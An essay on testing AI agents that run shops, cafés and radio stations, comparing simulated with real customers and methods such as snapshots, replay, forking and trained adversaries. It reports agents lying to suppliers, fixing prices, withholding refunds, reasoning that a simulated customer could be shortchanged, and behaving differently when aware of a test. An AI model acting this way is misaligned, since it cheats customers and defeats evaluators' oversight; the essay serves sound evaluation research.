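Suppose one customer in 200 sets out to exploit the shop's agent. A test with 20 simulated customers would include no exploiter about 90% of the time, even if they were a fair sample of real ones. A shop with 100 customers a day would meet one about every other day, and that person might tell others what worked.

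Simulators could easily leave out exploiters, the customers who do the most damage, without anyone noticing, because their absence would barely change the gap that Mehri and colleagues measure. If exploiters were 100 times rarer among simulated customers than among real ones, the gap would grow by only 0.005 × log 100, or about 0.023, which is less than a tenth of the smallest gap the study found for coding.

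Designers can add difficult customers by hand. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated customers who ask for services the agent can't provide, wander off the subject, lose patience or send half-finished messages. Each delay or failure makes them more likely to get angry. Agents running on several current models did markedly worse with these customers than with cooperative ones. But a checker reran every conversation in which the customer had not conveyed everything the agent needed, so the customers were annoying but not dishonest. Other researchers have simulated malice and emotional manipulation, but they have to think of the tricks in advance. Few would have thought of the onion contract that nearly caught the agents in Anthropic's shop.

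### Nothing to lose

A simulated customer loses no money when a parcel fails to arrive, which may affect how it judges the agent. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's conversations as more human-like than people did, by more than half the length of the scale, and expressed more willingness to use the agent again. If simulated customers are also more willing than people to return to a shop, a bad shop will keep a better reputation than it deserves.

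These studies may understate the problem because they compared simulated customers with people who were also acting. Those people followed a written task and had no refund of their own to lose. Real customers are probably less patient than either group, but these studies can't show by how much.

The agent may also reason that its customers can't be harmed. According to Petersson, Claude Fable 5 considered not refunding a simulated customer for a defective item because the customer wasn't real and nobody would be hurt. He finds this reasoning fair enough, but it means an evaluator can't tell whether the agent would treat a real customer the same way.

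Evaluation awareness usually worries researchers because a model might behave better when it suspects a test. In a simulated world it may also behave worse, like a person who robs a bank in a video game. Petersson says that Anthropic has found that its models behave differently the more they are aware of a simulation. The difficulty for the evaluator can be written as

r = q·a + (1 − q)·b

The rate of misconduct in a test is an average of the agent's rate when it thinks its customers are simulated and its rate when it doesn't, weighted by how often it thinks each. An agent that withholds 30% of refunds and believes half the time that its customers are simulated might withhold 60% from customers it thinks are simulated and none from the others, or 30% from everyone. The test result is the same, but only in the second case would the agent cheat real customers. Reading the agent's reasoning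 helps if it mentions the simulation, as Fable 5's did, although a model could also use the simulation as an excuse for something it would have done anyway.

### A review of 576 social simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, version dated September 2026) reviews 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. According to a November 2026 report by Huxiu, the review found that models could guess a study's purpose in 65.2% of tests, that 50.6% of prompts contained constraints that could shape the result, and that some group effects vanished or reversed when researchers reran the experiments.

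| Criterion | What it requires | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds or characters | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
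| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with human data, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 simulations met all six criteria, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. The percentages exclude simulations whose papers gave too little information. The reviewers think the true rates are lower because many papers do not publish their prompts.

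The 65.2% is the share of correct guesses when the reviewers gave six frontier models the instructions from each study and asked what it was testing. Models were right about 84% of the time for studies based on strategic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but only 25% of the time for open-ended agent societies, of which there were just ten. This is another reason to be careful about generalising from models' cooperation in textbook games to their behaviour elsewhere. In the reviewers' pilot study, older models guessed correctly 50.8% of the time. Newer models may be better at this, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the mix of studies also changed.

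Guessing a simulation's purpose when asked is different from thinking about it while acting. A model might also realise that a simulated town isn't real without guessing what it is meant to test. Fable 5 needed to know only that its customer was simulated.

The 50.6% figure is less certain. The paper's summary describes these prompts as containing constraints "that pre-determined the outcome", but the same six models judged only whether each study's instructions contained unnecessary steering. They flagged 50.6% of the studies on average, ranging from about 27% for Gemini to 72% for GPT-5.6. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to object to personality descriptions that the humans considered legitimate.

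The reviewers then reran five published experiments that had broken at least one criterion:

- In a study of fake news, the instructions had told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that sentence, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.
- In a study of friendships and feuds, agents had received a list of who liked whom. When they had to work this out from conversation instead, and could no longer recognise the theory, the share of groups that fitted it fell from 61% to 34%.
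- In a version of the telephone game, agents had instructions to pass messages on accurately. Without them, the messages drifted further from the original.
- In a study of herd behaviour, agents had read how many others chose each answer. When they discussed the question with others instead, they changed their answers less often.
- In a study of how social networks grow, the main result survived. A few agents still collected most of the friends, even when nobody could see how popular the others were.

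Only the telephone game comes close to a reversal, since agents that had seemed faithful messengers distorted what they heard. The reviewers chose experiments with known flaws and published code, so the fact that four of the five results changed doesn't mean that four fifths of the 576 would. The friendship study gives the best evidence that awareness matters. Agents had named the relevant theory in their reasoning, and hiding it lowered the share of groups that fitted by 26 percentage points. Replacing the list with conversation alone made almost no difference.

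The reviewers apply their criteria only to simulations that make claims about people. That mostly excludes Emergence World, which studies how AI agents behave among themselves, but the criteria cover a simulated shop whenever somebody uses its results to predict how an agent will treat real customers.

### Simulated shops and real ones

Andon Labs has run both simulated and real shops, which is the closest thing to a matched pair. The table compares failures its agents showed in each, including in the shop it ran with Anthropic.

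| Failure | Simulated shops | Real shops and café |
|---|---|---|
| Losing touch with the facts | Reported a $2 fee to the FBI | Promised to deliver goods in a blazer |
| Accepting terrible deals | Paid over $9,000 for a "membership" | Sold $50 of credit for $1 |
| Lying | Often to suppliers, to get a discount | Mostly to customers, to please them |
| Withholding refunds to save money | Common in some models | No reports |
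| Fixing prices with rivals | Common | No reports, and no rival agents |
| Discounts that spread by word of mouth | No reports | Yes |

Agents lost track of the facts and fell for bad offers in both the simulation and the real shops. However, simulated agents cheated suppliers and customers to make money, while agents in the real shops tended to give away their owner's money to please customers. Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers, but customers did the most harm to the real shops. Petersson says that when a customer asked the Stockholm café for a 99% discount, the agent, then running on Gemini, agreed.

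The café's agent also made a mistake that could not have occurred with a simulated vending machine, which never closes. After the agent was switched to GPT-5.5, staff asked it to justify the opening hours. It concluded that they were ideal because past sales showed nothing sold outside them, although the café had never opened at any other time. The shop in the earlier example made the same mistake when it stopped stocking a tea and concluded that nobody wanted it.

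The real and simulated settings differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why the agents' misconduct differed between them. Most of the published evidence from the real vending machines dates from 2025, while the reports of cartels and withheld refunds concern models released in 2026. The newer models may be less eager to please. GPT-5.5 turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free, and Petersson thought the deal might have been worth taking. Many customers of the real machines worked at AI companies and tried to fool the agent for fun, and staff had to approve important purchases. In the simulation, complaints about the agents had no effect, and at least Fable 5 knew that nobody would be hurt.

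Simulations and real shops also produce different kinds of evidence. Andon Labs can count lies across repeated simulated runs, but its accounts of real shops are mostly anecdotes, and a real agent may have withheld refunds without anyone writing about it. Comparing models within one real business is also hard. The café lost 6,000 over a few months under Gemini (Petersson didn't give the currency) and seemed to do better under GPT-5.5. But Gemini ran it during the publicity around its opening, and the café was quieter by the time GPT-5.5 took over.

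Performance improved over time in both the simulated and the real vending businesses. Scores in the simulation rose through 2025 and 2026, and Petersson says the real machines went from barely working to workable in about six months, after which the company moved on to harder businesses. The levels of performance were less similar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit on average in the first Vending-Bench in early 2025, while its successor, Sonnet 3.7, lost money in Anthropic's office that spring. This would be expected if simulated customers are easier to deal with, although a single shop is weak evidence.

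### When a simulation is good enough

Defenders of simulation can accept most of these objections and still find it useful. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026), the makers of Emergence World consider it the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world. Showing what an agent can do is a more modest aim than predicting how often it will do it, and one realistic case is enough. Petersson's simulated agents invented rival bids without being told to lie, which shows that they will lie for money in at least some circumstances, even if the supplier they lied to was GPT-4o.

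An agent's failure with a simulated counterparty is evidence of how it would behave with a real one if the failure doesn't depend on the counterparty doing something unrealistic and the agent didn't treat the case as a game. If the agent lies to a supplier, the lie counts whether or not the supplier believes it. A completed fraud needs a gullible partner, so its success is as much evidence about the partner as about the agent. But a clean record among polite simulated customers who volunteer everything is little evidence that the agent would behave well among real ones.

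Some tests need less realistic counterparties. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests whether agents ask users for help when needed, and its simulated user mainly has to give correct and natural answers. Its authors read 312 replies and judged four to be wrong. That check suits the test's purpose, but it would not detect simulated customers who are all polite in the same way, since each reply could be plausible on its own. If the real counterparties will also be language models, as in a market where firms' agents set prices against each other, their similarity to one another is part of what the evaluator wants to study.

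A second defence is that simulations can compare conditions even if their absolute numbers are wrong, but this is reliable only if the error is similar in each condition. For example, agent A might succeed 80% of the time in simulation and agent B 75%. If A copes badly with missing information, simulated customers who supply everything at once may inflate its score by 15 points and B's by only 5. With people, A would then succeed 65% of the time and B 70%. The error also varies between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues found an average gap between simulated and human success rates of 11.7 points for white American speakers of standard English, and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A comparison of how well an agent serves these groups would therefore need real participants.

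As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators use simulators to compare many agents, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and report whether the ranking holds.

A third defence is that researchers can calibrate simulators on human data. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) trained a system on a large collection of conversations to convert a recorded user's behaviour into a list of numbers, and that list into written instructions. A language model then plays a customer, using the instructions and example messages from similar users. The system can also generate new lists to create new customers. To check the system, they compared its results with 483 human conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time.

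| Model playing the customer | Gap without calibration | Gap with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 12 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 points | 9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 35 points |

The gap is the difference between the agent's success rate with recorded users and its success rate with a simulator imitating those users. Calibration narrowed the gap with one model, made no difference with another and widened it with the third. It did better than most other methods of giving a simulator a personality. One of the other methods scored best for naturalness with GPT-5.4 Mini but widened the gap from 9 points to 22, so a simulator can sound human without producing the results people do. Kantharuban and Mueller tested only one agent on these tasks and don't know whether calibration preserves the ranking of several agents.

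The success rate they matched is the benchmark's automatic score, which checks the final state of a database. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful. A simulator could therefore match the score perfectly and still wrongly predict whether a customer would come back.

Calibration works best for short conversations, with people like those who supplied the data and an agent they would treat much like the one in the recordings. The Lucas critique applies to everything else, because the recorded customers were responding to GPT-5.2 in a single conversation, and the recordings don't show how they would adapt to another agent. Better data is easy to collect for short tasks, since about 190 conversations are enough to estimate a success rate of 61% to within seven points. It is much harder to collect data on how customers treat an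 agent over 90 days, because 190 observations would require 190 shops.

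## Can a short test capture part of what long operation brings?

Evaluators won't open 190 shops to test one agent, but they can start a short test from a real shop's past, replay its old messages, speed up the clock or run the same moment many times. Each method brings a different part of long operation into the test.

### Starting on day 60

A test can start from a snapshot, which is a saved state of an environment and an agent's memory. Andon Labs takes snapshots of its live businesses. The agent's history is real up to the moment of the snapshot, and after that simulated people replace the real ones.

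In the hypothetical shop, the main supplier discovered on day 20 that the agent had lied about a rival's quote, and has charged more ever since. By day 60 the surcharges have exactly cancelled out the early savings. A fresh sandbox with the same bank balance would look like any healthy shop because it would leave out the supplier's reaction to the lie.

Suppose an evaluator instead copies the real ledger, messages, notes and permissions, and disconnects the copy from the real bank and email accounts. A language model reads the supplier's emails and plays the supplier, and the agent gets an hour to arrange the next order as cheaply as it can. Unlike in an ordinary test, the agent can apologise, look for another supplier, tell the owner about the lie or invent another quote. It also has the bank login, so the evaluator can see whether it pays anyone it shouldn't. If it invents a quote in 10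 of 25 runs, the estimated rate is 40%, with a standard error of about ten percentage points.

The test recovers what the agent has accumulated, but not how the agent would have reached day 60. This matters when the tested model is not the one that ran the shop. Suppose the new model lies 40% of the time when the records contain a discovered lie, and 2% of the time when they don't. If half of the old model's shops contain such a lie, the measured rate in tests that start from their records will be 21%. But if only a tenth of the new model's own shops would contain one, its rate in those shops would be 5.8%. The 21% would still be the right forecast for an owner who replaces the old model with the new one on day 60. Andon Labs made this kind of switch when it moved its café from Gemini to GPT-5.5.

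A snapshot also leaves out whatever nobody wrote down. The supplier may have warned other firms by telephone, and the assistant's growing dependence on the agent may appear in the files only as questions she stopped answering. The simulated supplier's next reply is a guess based on old emails. The test also ends after an hour, so the agent's behavior during it has no effect on how people treat the agent on day 61.

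Andon Labs, which runs radio stations with AI hosts, has used snapshots to repeat an incident at one of them. A listener asked for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and the host, running on Gemini, played it. According to Petersson, you couldn't tell from one incident how often this would happen, so the company copied the station and gave four models the request 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. But a model that would play it 10% of the time still has about a 7% chance of refusing 25 times in a row. In some runs, Gemini's reasoning mentioned the song's history and the need for care, but it still played the song.

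Petersson also says that starting from a real history greatly reduces an agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. When he asked a copy of the San Francisco store's agent, it said it was running "a very real store". He gave no measurements of this effect, and it will probably fade as the simulation goes on. Snapshots may therefore work better for one-hour tests than for tests that simulate months.

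### Replaying old conversations

An evaluator can also use a record of what real people wrote instead of simulating people. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as lying about the use of a tool. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.

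OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several releases, the typical forecast of a behavior's rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. The worst of these forecasts was wrong by a factor of 21, for a trick in which the model used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

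For GPT-5.4, replay did about as well on average as guessing that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was more useful where rates had changed, beating that guess in 8 of the 11 categories with a change of at least a factor of 1.5.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay setup and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The remaining error arises because the conversations began with an older model. Testing a new agent from day 60 of an old agent's run has the same problem. The error was small here, but each forecast covered only one reply in a chat. An agent's own earlier decisions probably matter more after 60 days of running a shop.

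A recorded customer can't react to the new agent, so the method misses adaptation after the first reply. OpenAI says users' adaptation to a new model is a possible source of error. It also says the method can't measure misconduct rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a shop with 100 messages a day would have one failure about every five and a half years, but a company running 10,000 such shops would have about five a day.

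Replay is harder for agents because the files and websites they use must respond as they did at the time. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate these responses in a study of 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. A second model, given a real run and a simulated one, mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5% once the first model could consult the original run, the code as it stood then, past tool responses and read-only network services. Since guessing would give 50%, the imitation was nearly perfect by this measure.

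### Running the clock fast

A simulation can also skip the hours when nothing happens. In Vending-Bench, for example, an agent can make a simulated year of decisions in a few hours or days of real time. Unlike a snapshot of day 60, the simulation includes what led up to it.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a whole industry over 40 monthly rounds, with AI companies, a benchmark publisher, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers. Language models made the institutions' strategic decisions, while fixed rules governed the customers. They tested whether keeping test questions secret would bring scores closer to what customers experience. Secrecy narrowed the gap on most of the simulated benchmarks but widened it on a few.

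Dave and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses to test, partly because they had to choose many of the numbers themselves. For example, a company's spending decisions take effect as a three-month average, to represent the delay between planning and doing. The designer also has to set the pace at which people adapt, and running the simulation faster doesn't show which pace is right. In the earlier discount example, where requests grew by 20% a day, the shop was losing about $133 a day after 18 days. If the designer had assumed 10%, the loss would have been about $28 a day.

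Some environments are also hard to speed up. Emergence World, for example, uses live weather and news. Akkil and colleagues can switch these off to make runs repeatable, but then the agents no longer face unplanned events.

### Training an adversary

Customers of Anthropic's shop took weeks to learn which requests the agent would grant. An evaluator could shorten this process by training a second model against a fixed copy of the agent. The second model would hold thousands of conversations with the agent and receive a reward for each dollar of undeserved discount it obtained, so training would reinforce the tactics that worked.

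Published tests come close to this but don't quite do it. *SODE* includes opponents that follow extortion rules in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They cooperate with a probability that depends on the previous round and is set so that they profit from a partner who keeps cooperating. Models trained mainly to follow instructions were often reluctant to retaliate, and so were easy to exploit. Several models trained to reason at length became more cooperative with cooperative partners after a brief reminder to maximise their total score across all the rounds. The extortionate opponents react to the agent but never learn. In OpenAI's replay study, the researchers improved the imitator and the detector against each other over eight rounds, but they did this to make the test more realistic, not to attack the agent.

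A trained adversary would reveal that a weakness exists, but not when customers would find it. Suppose one in every 1,000 requests exploits the weakness. An adversary guessing at random would have about a 95% chance of finding it in 3,000 attempts. In a shop where one customer in 200 is an exploiter, about 45 exploiters would come in over 90 days. If each tried five requests, the chance that any of them found it would be about 20%. An adversary also would not reproduce a supplier who gradually comes to trust the agent, or honest customers who leave because the agent has become suspicious of them.

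### Planting a past

An evaluator can write an agent's history by hand instead of waiting for it to accumulate. The evaluator can then change one part of that history and keep everything else the same.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested how agents respond to a predecessor's mistakes. An agent managed a stock portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from others urged it to favour low-emission companies. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o mini kept to its goal. The researchers then gave the other models a record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from the goal, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Two models that reason before acting, versions of Gemini and Claude, usually seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1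 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the goal.

In a related test, many models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. The shop's agent might stop signing bad contracts but keep honouring the old ones. In the first test, however, every model that took over from GPT-4o mini used the record of the same run, so another record might have misled different models.

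Menon and colleagues also had models continue from their own history. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, its original instructions were changed to tell it to minimise emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit unless it used its reasoning mode. So an agent's own history, and not just one supplied by others, can keep it pursuing an old goal.

Planting a reputation is simpler. *SODE* introduces an agent to a stranger with a high, medium or low public score and a short history, and measures how much more the agent cooperates with high scorers. It also tells the agent whether its choice will be public or anonymous. *CoopEval* found that models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners with no history yet, so a planted record can have the opposite of its intended effect. These tests show whether the agent uses what it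 knows about others. To plant a reputation for the agent itself, an evaluator would have to give simulated suppliers a story about it, such as two late payments, and the suppliers' response would be a language model's guess.

Other benchmarks artificially create the clutter that builds up over long operation. *LOCA-bench* (2026) keeps a task the same but expands the environment, for example by adding university courses and announcements that the agent has to search. *AgentLongBench* (2026) generates long histories by having an agent query a puzzle that responds by fixed rules, rather than by stitching documents together, which often loses the links between cause and effect. Both could show that an agent fails once it has too much to keep track of, but not whether it would let the clutter build up in its own shop.

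### Running one moment many times

In forking, an evaluator copies a state many times and lets each copy continue separately. Differences between the copies reveal path dependence. Copies can diverge even when nobody changes anything. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of the same model on the same programming task, with the model set to always pick the most likely next word. The runs produced identical text for the first 93 tokens, then diverged, and only one succeeded.

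*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) reran group discussions among models from just before a chosen message. In 15 cases, a model's two likeliest next words had been nearly tied and its message came out differently. The later discussion differed in wording in all 15, and the final decision differed in three. The researchers selected these cases, so one in five isn't a general rate. Replaying the discussion unchanged typically produced no later difference in preferences, so the equipment alone probably doesn't explain the changes.

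Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, did this on a much larger scale. Agents read the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, they created one world where agents judged alone and 16 worlds of 720 agents each, where agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. These 16 worlds started with no recommendations, and in half of them the most recommended songs also came first.

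When agents judged songs alone, random halves of the population chose almost the same ones. When they saw the counts, different songs became popular in different worlds. With counts alone, the agents' recommendations differed from independent judgment by about nine times as much as people's had in a classic experiment with the same design, and by about four times as much when the popular songs were listed first. The comparison is rough, since the people listened to and downloaded real songs. The herding came from a feedback loop between agents, so testing each model alone would have missed it.

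Forks from a late snapshot can understate path dependence because they share the same past. In the earlier example of two teas, each sale made further sales of the same tea more likely. If the first 60 sales split evenly, a tea's long-run share would have a standard deviation of about six percentage points across copies made at that moment, compared with about 29 across copies made before the first sale. Measuring how much early luck matters therefore requires early forks as well.

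### Does the first week predict the rest?

Akkil and colleagues think the start of a long run may predict the rest of it, which would let an evaluator stop after a few days. In their five worlds, the crime curves separated within the first week, and the researchers describe the outcomes as essentially fixed by then.

The claim is weaker than it sounds. Two of the five worlds died out within that week, so the week's data already included their outcomes. Each world also used a different model or mix of models, so the early differences may only reflect which model was running, which the researchers already knew. In the mixed world, crime rose quickly and then levelled off, so a forecast that extended the early rise would have been too high.

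A proper test would need many runs of each model, so that forecasters had to tell apart runs that differed only by chance. They would record their predictions after the first hour, day and week, before anyone saw the rest of the run. Their forecasts would also have to beat two simpler guesses, one based on the model's name and one based on its conduct on hour-long tasks. With too few runs, a forecaster could score well by luck. If the model's name alone gives the right outcome 60% of the time, a forecaster who knew nothing more would still get at least 16 of 20 runs right about one time in 20.

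No published study seems to meet all these conditions, but some meet part of them. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts in advance, but only for single replies. Hashemi and colleagues ran eight worlds for each model under each kind of influence and compared them with agents judging alone. With counts alone, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did for 12 of the 13 models, and when popular songs came first, they did so for all 13. Observing the start of a run was therefore more informative than testing the agents separately. But the researchers calculated this afterwards, and each agent acted only once, so it is weak evidence about an agent that runs a shop for months.

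Early prediction has worked less well for single agents on tasks of minutes or hours. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran each of 100 tasks ten times with four models and tested whether agreement between the runs at their second step predicted a correct answer. The scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that measures of a model's uncertainty did little to predict failure until a research task was nearly over. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) tested and rejected the idea that one wrong action early on decides a run. Failing runs drifted gradually, and those that left the usual path early had already been following it less closely.

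*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) seems to disagree. It examined 95 failed runs in full and found that the fault typically entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. This could be consistent with the earlier result if early errors are visible in what an agent writes but not in its uncertainty. *AgentForesight* (2026) supports this reading. It trained a small model to monitor an agent during a run and raise an alarm at the first decisive error. This model did better than larger general-purpose ones. For a shop, reading the first week's messages might therefore work better than computing a score from them. But all 95 runs failed, so they don't show how often successful runs contain similar early errors, which a forecaster would need to know.

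### Is safety a property of the model or of the system?

One view is that a model carries its conduct from one setting to another. The copied radio station is good evidence for this because four models faced the same history and the same request, and their rates ranged from zero to over 90%. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues report that the risk researcher Kade broke the rules in 0.07% of its actions when Claude played it and 3.6% when Grok did. GPT-5.1 kept to its goal after reading a record that misled other models, so a short test may be able to measure resistance to bad surroundings. Short tests also have a practical argument in their favor, since a developer releases one model into thousands of businesses and can't test it in every one.

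The comparison between the two Kades doesn't clearly show the effect of the model, because their neighbours also differed. Claude's Kade lived in the mixed world, while Grok's had the same role but lived among nine other Grok agents.

The other view is that evaluators can certify only the whole deployed system. Two results support it. In the song experiment, every model made stable choices alone and unstable ones alongside others, and Grok's violation rate fell sharply in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues also cite a proof that if a base model has any chance of producing some behaviour, a prompt of limited length can bring it out. Training can therefore make misconduct rarer without ruling it out. They recommend testing agents in representative mixtures. But a system certificate may no longer apply when the shop finds a new supplier or a rival's agent switches to another model.

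Both sides can accept that conduct depends on the model and its surroundings. An evaluator needs to know whether the surroundings change how models rank, as well as how often each one breaks the rules. Suppose model A breaks the rules in 1% of its actions among peaceful neighbours and 2% among hostile ones, while model B does so in 3% and 6%. An evaluator would prefer A after a test in either setting. But if A's rate rose from 1% to 8% and B's from 3% to 4%, an evaluator who tested only among peaceful neighbours would choose the wrong model for a hostile market.

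In Emergence World, the rankings fit the first pattern better and the rates fit the second better. Gemini had the highest violation rate and Claude the lowest, both in their own worlds and in the mixed one. Grok and GPT-5-mini changed places, but they committed so few violations in the mixed world that their order there could easily be due to chance. But Grok's rate fell about tenfold between the two settings. An operator could have relied on tests of the separate worlds to choose between models, but not to estimate how much misconduct to expect.

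An experiment to settle the matter would put every model in the same role among every kind of neighbour, and repeat each combination many times. If the models ranked in the same order in hour-long tests as in the worlds, the short tests would be enough for choosing a model. If the order depended on the neighbours, evaluators would have to test the mixture of agents. The researchers could also move some agents, with their memories, from a violent world to a peaceful one. If an agent stayed violent there, its past would still be affecting its behaviour, as happened with some models in the stock-trading test. In that case, neither the model nor its current surroundings would be enough to predict what it does.

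### What each method recovers

The table rates each method separately, but evaluators can combine them. Andon Labs, for example, forks its snapshots.

| Method | Adaptation | Reputation | Accumulation | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Partly recovered: records contain past reactions, but simulators supply the next ones | Partly recovered: complaints are on file, private opinions are not | Recovered: the real money, debts, notes and permissions come with the copy | Partly recovered: old loops have left traces, but an hour is too short for new ones |
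| Replay | Not recovered: recorded people can't react to the new agent | Partly recovered: people's messages reflect their opinion of the old agent | Partly recovered: the records hold what the old agent gathered | Not recovered: the new agent's replies never change the next message |
| Fast clock | Partly recovered: the designer chooses how fast people learn | Partly recovered: it forms only if counterparties can remember | Recovered: money, stock and debts follow from the agent's own choices | Recovered: the agent lives with its own results for months of simulated time |
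| Trained adversary | Partly recovered: it learns to exploit the agent, but ordinary customers don't change | Not recovered: it looks for weaknesses and has no trust to lose | Not recovered: the agent resets between attempts | Not recovered: the agent doesn't carry results forward |
| Planted history | Not recovered: it supplies a past, but no new reactions | Partly recovered: the agent responds to a record that nobody earned | Partly recovered: the agent inherits debts or clutter it didn't choose | Partly recovered: it shows whether an agent continues a bad pattern, not whether it would start one |
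| Forking | Partly recovered: copies show a range of reactions, all simulated | Partly recovered: early luck can change who trusts whom, if counterparties remember | Partly recovered: copies show how later gains vary, but share one past | Recovered: the spread between copies shows how far loops amplify small differences |
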